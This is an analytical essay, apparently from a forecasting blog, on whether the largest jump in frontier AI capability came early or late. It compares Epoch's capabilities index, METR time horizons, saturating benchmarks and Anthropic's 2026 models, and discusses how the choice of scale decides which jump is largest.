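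Any record set between 23 October and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 would make its jump smaller. There may have been one, because Globaia's dashboard counts 12 times that the record passed between laboratories, whereas the September table has nine. Both series end with an Anthropic model, so extra trades between Anthropic and OpenAI alone would add an even number, not three. Either a third company held the record for a while, or the refit rearranged some older records. GPT-6.2 Astra could also have taken part of the gain if it came out first. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it as the other model at the top of the index.

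A proper comparison needs Epoch's November scores for o1-mini, Claude Fable 5.2 and every record holder in between. Until those are available, o1-mini has the better claim to the largest jump. Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between 6.4 and 8.3 points in all three earlier versions of the index, while the best current figure for Claude Fable 5.2's lead is 5 points and could easily be lower. A two-point revision would be enough to reverse the order, and Epoch has made several revisions of that size in 2026.

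### How uncertain is the largest jump?

The published intervals are wide compared with most of the jumps. Even within the September table, o1-mini and o1 are about equally likely to have made the larger jump. Because o1-mini's score ends one jump and begins the next, a lower true score would shrink o1-mini's jump and increase o1's by the same amount. A score of 136.3 instead of 136.64 would reverse the order, and o1-mini's 90% interval extends down to 132.97.

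Assuming independent and approximately normal errors, o1-mini's jump has roughly a 30% chance of being larger than o1's if the distribution for o1-mini is centred on the middle of its interval. The chance is about 54% if the published score is used as the median and the two sides of the interval are treated separately. Which of the two jumps was larger hardly affects whether the largest jump came early or late, because the models were released three months apart.

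The more important possibility is that the largest jump came late in the period. GPT-5.5 Pro's jump of 3.16 points is the largest of 2026 in the table. If the errors in its score and GPT-5.4 Pro's are independent, the 90% interval for that jump is about −0.8 to 7.1 points, so it could have been larger than o1-mini's.

But the errors are probably not independent. Both models come from the same developer and were presumably tested on many of the same benchmarks. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of one of those benchmarks, both scores come out too high, and most of the error cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.8, the interval for the jump narrows to 1.4–4.9, which excludes a jump as large as 6.64.

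Shared errors don't always cancel. If the difficulties of the hardest benchmarks are wrong in a way that compresses the upper end of the scale, the index understates every recent jump, and comparing neighbouring models won't reveal the error. The scale above GPT-5 would have to be compressed by about half for GPT-5.5 Pro's jump to be larger than o1-mini's. That would be a large error, but the estimated distance between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled between September and November.

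Errors also distort the sequence of records. A model is more likely to set a record if its score is overestimated, and the next model then has a higher score to beat. An overestimate therefore tends to produce a large jump followed by a small one or none. Some of the jumps of less than half a point may not be real improvements.

Epoch can already estimate the position of the largest jump better than the published intervals allow. For its September trends, it resampled the benchmark data 500 times and refitted the index each time. Finding the largest jump in each fit would give the probability that it falls at each position, with the shared errors included. The new Bayesian version should allow the same calculation, since Barry's stated reasons for it include comparing models directly.

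### The same jump in years of progress

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier rose by 3.81 points in 15 months, or about 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's 6.64-point gain equals 2.2 years of progress. Subtracting the twelve weeks since the previous record, as AI Impacts does, leaves a discontinuity of 2.0 years.

The rate depends on which models one includes. Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models runs to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's jump falls to 1.1 years. Globaia's November score for GPT-4 has a similar effect because it is lower, which makes the early rate about 6 points a year even without the later models.

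After 2024 the frontier rose so fast that a jump of any plausible size was small when measured in years of progress. At 14 points a year, a 7-point jump is half a year of progress. A ten-year discontinuity, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would require a jump of 140 points, nearly four times the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch's trend, fitted to the September data, predicted a score of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. If Globaia's 174 were on the same scale, Claude Fable 5.2 would be at the upper edge of that interval, but only about five months ahead of the trend.

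In the older data, the largest jump in points is GPT-3.5's 8.65, but measured in years of progress it is a discontinuity of only four weeks. The first three record holders in that data appeared within about seven weeks, so the early trend is extremely steep. Anyone measuring jumps in years of progress on the index would therefore choose o1-mini as the largest, however many points later models gain, unless progress first slows down again.

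### Epoch's tests for a change of pace

Epoch's analysis of the September data fits one straight line to the ten leading non-reasoning models and another to the thirteen leading reasoning models. The reasoning line begins at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The arrival of reasoning models therefore looks like a step of 4.7 points followed by a steeper slope.

The faster growth among reasoning models raised scores more than the initial jump did. If the non-reasoning trend had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144, 18 points below the reasoning trend. The initial jump accounts for fewer than 5 of those points. A government that had prepared perfectly for o1-mini's jump but expected the old pace to resume would have been much further off two years later than on the day of release.

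The pace increased because jumps became both larger and more frequent. Before o1-mini, there were four jumps in 15 months, averaging 0.95 points. After o1, there were eleven in 18 months, averaging 1.80 points. Frequency rose by a factor of 2.4 and average size by a factor of 1.9. Only the increase in size is evidence against exchangeability, and four early jumps are too few to establish that increase. If the 15 jumps were exchangeable, a rank test would show a size difference at least this large about one time in ten.

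Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, because non-reasoning models also began improving faster. They gained 3.8 points in the 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 points in the eight months after it, so their rate rose from 3 to about 11 points a year. Epoch's single slope of 6 points a year averages over this change. Developers may have started using some of the new training methods in models that don't reason step by step.

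Epoch's earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, tried 5,000 dates for a single bend in the frontier series and chose the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8 points per year before the bend (90% interval 6–11) and 15 after it (13–18). When Epoch resampled the series 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than a straight one about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the scoring penalised the bent line's extra parameters.

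Reasoning models could still explain the bend, even though its 90% interval ends in August 2024, before o1-mini came out. The two segments had to meet, so the fitted line would have to start bending before a jump in scores to reach the points after it. The score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, apparently dated four months too early, would also have pulled the bend earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction and compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the data, tested its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Testing predictions is stricter than checking how closely a curve fits, because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly.

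Epoch ran the comparison on four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a step between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the new pace is constant or still increasing. More frequent releases don't explain the result, which held when Epoch removed their effect by drawing straight lines between records.

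WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch warns that the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

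The frontier series also mixes several companies, and OpenAI made 12 of the 17 jumps. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that only OpenAI sped up in 2024. On this reading, Anthropic's models continued at their old rate until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar factor. The frontier's 2024 speed-up would then mark when one company adopted a method and took the lead. A company that adopted the method later could speed up just as sharply without the frontier doubling its pace again.

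## Time horizons, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: how the scale chooses the largest jump

Other measures of AI capability use different scales from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete, tends to multiply from one release to the next, so recent gains in hours are far bigger than earlier ones. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so gains must shrink as the best systems approach that limit. The same models can therefore have their largest jump at the end of the series on one measure and in the middle on another.

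### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines the length of each task as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its 2026 suite, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). AI agents attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

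METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^β

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the task is as long as the horizon, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

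OpenAI's o3 has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so its β is 1, which means that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. Claude Opus 4.6 has horizons of 719 and 70 minutes, so its β is 0.6 and halving the length multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. A 50% chance of success also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts by the same agent at the same task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

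### The record horizons

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reproduces METR's time horizon estimates for 19 models. The table includes the models that beat every earlier one, and its last two columns are calculated from their time horizons.

| Release | Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Jump (minutes) | Jump (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 4.0 | – | – |
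| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 4.4 | 0.70 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | 20.3 | 8.9 | 0.83 |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 20.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 38.8 | 18.3 | 0.92 |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.4 | 21.6 | 0.64 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 119.7 | 59.3 | 0.99 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 203.0 | 83.3 | 0.76 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 224.3 | 21.3 | 0.14 |
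| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 293.0 | 68.7 | 0.39 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 352.2 | 59.2 | 0.27 |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 718.8 | **366.6** | **1.03** |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the largest jump in time horizon, whether measured in minutes or in doublings. Its jump of 6.1 hours is more than four times the next largest and over half of the total rise, but in doublings it is only slightly larger than o3's.

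The choice of scale also affects whether jumps appear to be growing. Measured in minutes, eight of the twelve jumps were records, which is strong evidence of a trend because it would happen in only about one random order in 1,200. Measured in doublings, five were records, which is almost no evidence of a trend because a random order produces at least that many 13% of the time.

If we start the series earlier, which jump is largest depends on the scale. METR (2026), which introduced the suite of 228 tasks, kept the horizon estimates from an older suite for three early models. These were 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's jump was then the largest in doublings, at 2.7, or 3.2 if we use its score of 5.4 minutes on the older suite. In minutes, it was about a hundredth the size of Opus 4.6's jump. METR tested few models from those years, so the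 early jumps may each combine several smaller ones.

### Why the latest jump in hours is usually the largest

If a time horizon starts at one minute and doubles ten times, it ends at 1,024 minutes. The last jump accounts for 512 of the 1,023 minutes gained, more than the other nine combined, although all ten jumps are equal when measured in doublings.

The same is true of any release that at least doubles the record, however irregular earlier progress was. Such a release adds at least as much as the entire old record, and no earlier jump can have been that large.

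The final jump is often the largest in minutes even when it isn't the largest multiple. If we shuffle METR's twelve jumps and keep the factor by which each multiplies the horizon, the final jump is the largest in minutes in about 67% of the possible orders. It is the largest in doublings in one order out of twelve, or 8%. A forecaster who thinks the order of the multipliers is uninformative should therefore expect the largest jump in minutes near the end of the series, whenever the series ends.

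To beat Opus 4.6's jump as measured in minutes, the next record holder needed a horizon of 18.1 hours, 51% longer than the old record. Eight of the twelve past jumps were at least that large in percentage terms. Globaia puts the best horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours, so the next record fell just short.

### How firm is Opus 4.6's jump?

In May 2026, METR added a warning that it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this task suite. The suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. If an agent succeeds at most of these tasks, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

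Opus 4.6 was already close enough to this limit for the uncertainty to matter. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing the result, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative but didn't take the exact figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

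METR's own checks show how easily the estimate changes. In one check, METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This can only improve the model's results, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had originally failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures required a shallower logistic curve, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

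Another check left out the tasks whose text is public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just especially good at the optimisation problems among them. If GPT-5.2's horizon stays at 352 minutes, Opus 4.6's jump shrinks to 79 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5's. Measured in doublings, the largest jump would then be o3's.

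Requiring a higher success rate also changes which model made the largest jump. At 80% success, o3 made the largest jump in minutes, from 12.1 to 30.0, and o1-preview made the largest in doublings, from 1.7 minutes to 4.4. Opus 4.6 raised the record by only four minutes, and a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that it lies almost exactly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on this measure. So for someone who wants to know which tasks an agent can do fairly reliably, the largest jump came in 2024 or 2025, depending on the scale.

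The 2025 jumps are also open to question. *how to game the metr plot* argues that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where that year's progress took place, so training that happened to resemble a few of them could change a model's time horizon considerably.

When a benchmark suite is too easy for a model, the estimate of its time horizon can have no upper limit, which makes it impossible to tell how large a jump the model has made. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and its estimated horizon was 7.2 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to infinity.

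### When did the trend steepen?

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said that growth might have accelerated in 2024. With the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth really did speed up, from about threefold a year to tenfold, and that the faster growth will probably fade in 2026 or 2027 as developers run out of room to expand reinforcement learning.

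Fitting a line with a single bend to the record holders puts the change in early 2024. To test that date, the line was refitted thousands of times, each time without a random fifth of the models. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024. The rest spread much further back than forward, with one date in twenty at or before the start of 2023 and one in twenty after mid-May 2024.

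People disagree about the cause of the bend. It comes before the first reasoning models, and several models that don't reason step by step already seemed to be on the faster trend. Some people therefore credit reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers may have used before they trained models to reason at length. But, as with Epoch's index, an early bend doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

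The choice of tasks may also explain part of the bend. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models were completing the last of the short ones at about the time of the bend. A long task requires many steps in a row to go right, so a small improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. Steady improvement could then look like acceleration when models reach the longer tasks. METR's revision shows that the choice of tasks affects the measured trend, since the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one.

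Whatever the cause, the jumps did not get larger in doublings. There were two in the 15 months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging 0.76 doublings, and ten in the next 19 months, averaging 0.60. The pace rose because records became more frequent, which by itself makes a late date more likely for the largest jump. (METR doesn't test every model, so some of the change in frequency may come from its choice of models.)

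The expected slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR presented new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

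If that means 40 hours, the record had risen by about 23 hours since April. If three or fewer releases produced that rise, at least one of them made a larger jump in hours than Opus 4.6 did. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but we would expect larger jumps in hours if the record kept doubling.

### Scores with a maximum

A percentage score has the opposite tendency. Suppose a model's hidden ability rises by exactly one unit with each release, and its score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve. Nine successive releases might score as follows:

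| Ability | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Jump (points) | – | 2.9 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

Every release improved by the same amount, but the largest jumps in score, on either side of 50%, are eight times as large as the first and last. Forecasters would see progress accelerate rapidly if they looked at the early scores and stall if they looked at the late ones.

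Log-odds undo this distortion if the curve is logistic. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equals the ability in the table. A rise from 95.3% to 99.9% is smaller in percentage points than a rise from 50% to 55%, but nearly twenty times as large in log-odds.

The choice of scale also matters for actual benchmarks. According to Globaia, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has risen from under 2% to 52%, and the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified has risen from 31% to 83%. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but in log-odds FrontierMath's gain is at least 4.0 and SWE-bench's is 2.4.

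### Three benchmarks that rose quickly

Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains the benchmark's hardest problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans could solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz.

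The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best score was 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

| Benchmark | Period | Rise in best score (points) | Rise in log-odds |
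|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 – Sep 2026 | about 93 | 6.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Mar – Nov 2026 | over 78 | over 5.9 |
| Remote Labor Index | Oct 2025 – Nov 2026 | 38.8 | 3.3 |

Anthropic reports Remote Labor Index scores of about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If no model scored between that and Fable 5.2, Fable 5.2's jump was about 20 points. All earlier gains added up to 18.5 points, so no single earlier jump could have been larger.

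In log-odds, however, the earlier rise was 2.3 and Fable 5.2's jump was 1.0. Unless the earlier rise was spread over three or more releases, one of those releases made a larger jump than Fable 5.2. The best score is still below 50%, so if ability keeps rising steadily, the jumps in percentage points may keep growing before they shrink.

The record on FrontierMath Tier 4 has already been through the whole curve. If eleven releases had each raised it by the same amount in log-odds, the first would have gained 4 points, those near the middle about 15 each, and the last 2. If these releases were evenly spaced, the largest jumps in points would have come around January 2026, halfway up the scale, even though every release was an equal improvement. No future model can raise the record by more than 2.4 points, so the largest jump in points on this benchmark is certainly in the past. AI could still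 make its largest advance in mathematics later, because this limit comes from the test's maximum score.

On ARC-AGI-3, log-odds are unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 91%, but a few lucky answers could produce the smaller scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than on the standard one. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so it has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. The difference between the setups is 3.7 if the replacement is 99% and 6.0 if it is 99.9%, so this arbitrary choice can decide which jump is the largest.

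The setup also affects results outside ARC-AGI-3. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. Running GPT-5 inside a purpose-built agent raised its time horizon from 0.56 hours to 1.44, or 1.4 doublings. That is a larger jump than any in METR's series since GPT-4, and it didn't require a new model.

### Does capability have a natural unit?

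Benchmark scores may rank models correctly without measuring how far apart they are. A balance can confirm that a kilogram added to a light load weighs the same as a kilogram added to a heavy one, but no comparable test shows whether going from 5% to 15% on a mathematics exam is as great an improvement as going from 85% to 95%.

In a series of record levels, each jump starts where the previous one ended, so jumps never overlap. We can therefore make any jump the largest by stretching the part of the scale it covers and compressing the rest, without changing the order of any two models. Without a reason to prefer one scale, the question of whether the largest jump came early or late has no answer.

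A combined index such as Epoch's could supply the missing unit and avoid a ceiling, but it gets its equal intervals by assuming a logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 90% to 98% is 1.5 times as large as a rise from 50% to 75%. On a Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives that METR tried for its horizons, it is 13 times as large. The curves differ much less for middling scores, so the choice of curve matters most for the newest models, because few tests are hard enough to give them middling scores.

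Benchmark designers also build new tests to distinguish between the leading models, and these tests may concentrate on skills that developers have just improved. The index would then increasingly measure those skills, and could show an acceleration that did not occur in others.

Task length looks more promising, since an hour is a real unit that has nothing to do with AI. However, the length of a task depends on who does it. METR's testers had less background knowledge than people who do the same work in their jobs, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts. If experts are always three times as fast, every horizon shrinks to a third and the largest jump stays where it is. METR (2026) also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, but if that ratio were constant, the largest jump would come at the same point for both, whether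 measured in hours or in doublings.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal differences in hours correspond to equal differences in ability. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time, which supports counting doublings instead of hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

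This makes the jumps in 2024, when the record rose from 4 minutes to 39, less important relative to those in 2025 and 2026. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship may not continue beyond the longest tasks tested. Even within that range, their measure of difficulty is based on the chance of success at METR's tasks, so it is a reason to prefer doublings only for this kind of work.

Money is the other external unit. A jump worth two million dollars is twice as valuable as a jump worth one million, however the underlying ability changed, so dollars are the right unit for someone who cares about economic effects. But dollar value doesn't measure capability. METR points out that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs.

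Which jump is largest can depend on whether we count jobs or dollars. If one release adds ten jobs worth $100 each and the next adds one job worth $10,000, the first is the larger jump in number of jobs and the second is the larger in value. The price of a job may also fall once AI can do it cheaply, so a series in dollars partly reflects changes in the market.

Practical standards often have thresholds too. Hong tested six models on real work at Epoch, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful. On such measures, the largest jump can come late even if ability rises steadily, as it did when aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic.

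### What doesn't depend on the scale

Every order-preserving scale gives the same list of record levels, with the same dates and record holders, and the same answers to questions about fixed thresholds, such as when a model first reached a one-hour horizon. If one jump covers the whole of another, it is also larger on every such scale. For example, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gain from o3 to GPT-5. But we can't use this to compare successive jumps in the same series, because neither covers the other.

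The time that competitors take to catch up doesn't depend on the scale either. In METR's data, GPT-4 led for almost a year before another company's model, Claude 3 Opus, matched it. The next longest lead was o3's, at seven months, although on METR's older suite Grok 4 overtook it after three. No other record holder up to GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of its rivals for four months. The longest lead therefore came at the very start of the series, even though the largest jump in hours came at the end.

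Catch-up time has its own bias, since leads last longer when companies release models less often. It also depends on which models METR tested, and METR cautions that its results are not a complete record of the most capable ones. But it measures how long one company had an ability that nobody else could offer, which matters to governments and competitors.

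## Anthropic's models in 2026: a single jump or a faster trend

Public capability series include only models that outsiders can test. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. In the autumn, it showed METR the scores of other models it had never released. Anthropic's AI may already be speeding up its own development, and such a speedup is the most commonly cited reason to expect the largest jump to come late.

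### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, in the system card (a document of test results) for Mythos Preview. The AECI uses Epoch's method and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

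To test whether the pace of progress had changed, Anthropic fitted two straight lines, meeting at a chosen break point, to its own successive record holders and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, gives the slopes for two of these break points. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, with the break at Opus 4.6.

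Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, and its system card used a simpler comparison. A single line fitted to Anthropic's eight record holders up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it, a gap that Anthropic considers within the normal error.

### How the break point changes the ratio

Suppose the earlier line rises by *b* points a year, and the newest model lies *d* points above it, *g* years after the break. A second line that leaves the first at the break and passes through the newest model has a slope of *b* + *d*/*g*. The ratio of the two slopes is therefore

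1 + *d*/(*b* × *g*)

The ratio grows as the break moves closer to the newest model, even though *d* stays the same. With the break at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.6. It would have been about 6 if Anthropic had announced the same model one month after Opus 4.6 instead of two. With the break at Opus 4.5, ten weeks before Opus 4.6, the later line must also fit Opus 4.6, and the ratio falls to 1.9 if Opus 4.6 was on the old trend.

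These results are close to Anthropic's 1.86 and roughly in line with its 4.28. They can't match exactly, because the earlier slope was about 15.7 in one system card and 13.6 in the other.

A late break also makes the ratio sensitive to error. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on one score, and a two-point error in that score changes the ratio by 0.9. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so an error of that size is plausible. By the same method, even Opus 4.7 would have had a ratio of 1.4 if it had been the newest record holder.

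The "over eight months" in the blog's title comes from multiplying two months by 4.28, so it has the same problem. The blog's other estimate is more reliable. It uses scores read off Anthropic's graph, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. At the earlier rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. It took two, so the discontinuity is about four months. The 5.8 points in the Opus 4.7 system card give a discontinuity of about five months. On Epoch's index, o1-mini was two years ahead of the trend, though mostly because earlier progress had been slow.

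### Model size, computing power or better research

Mythos Preview may have scored so well because it was larger. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new tier above Opus in size. When a company trains a larger model after putting it off, it gets a gain that it can't repeat without increasing size again. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation, since it came out at almost the same time, belonged to the smaller tier and scored close to the earlier trend line. But a research advance that came too late for Opus 4.7 would have produced the same pattern.

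Computing power is a closely related explanation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos Preview. According to the forecasting blog, this is roughly in line with Epoch's long-run trend in training computation. It could still have been a sharp increase for Anthropic, in which case later models might return to a slower pace.

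Anthropic credits human research. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive.

Anthropic had other reasons to doubt that AI had doubled its pace. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the new model's own contribution would appear only in its successors. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but testing new ideas also takes computing power. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had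 reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Outsiders disagreed about the size of the jump. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the AECI scores to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive gain. The forecasting blog suspected errors in the conversion because at least one older model's score did not match the public figure. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI combined about fifteen public benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

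One of Anthropic's outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test what the model found, but noted that the answers were unusually easy to check. A general index may well show a modest gain while particular skills improve sharply, so Naam's result and Epoch's could both be right.

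### A jump missing from the public frontier

Epoch's public frontier table has no entry for the withheld Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5 raised the record by only 0.77 points when it came out in June. The models Anthropic released between the two were no stronger than Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8, released in late May, did not extend the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

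The public jump was small largely because of timing. On 7 April the best public score was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.55. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, which scored 162.48, releasing it publicly on 7 April would have raised the record by 3.9 points. That would have been the largest jump of 2026 in Epoch's September data, and GPT-5.5 Pro would not have set a record. But Mythos Preview would have needed a score of 165.2, nearly three points above Fable 5's, to beat o1-mini's jump of 6.64 points.

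Delaying a release can make the public jump smaller, because competitors raise the record in the meantime. It can also make the jump larger, if a company well ahead of its competitors saves up a year of internal improvements for its next release.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

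METR included models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR placed each one on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The benchmark evidence was that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

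That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

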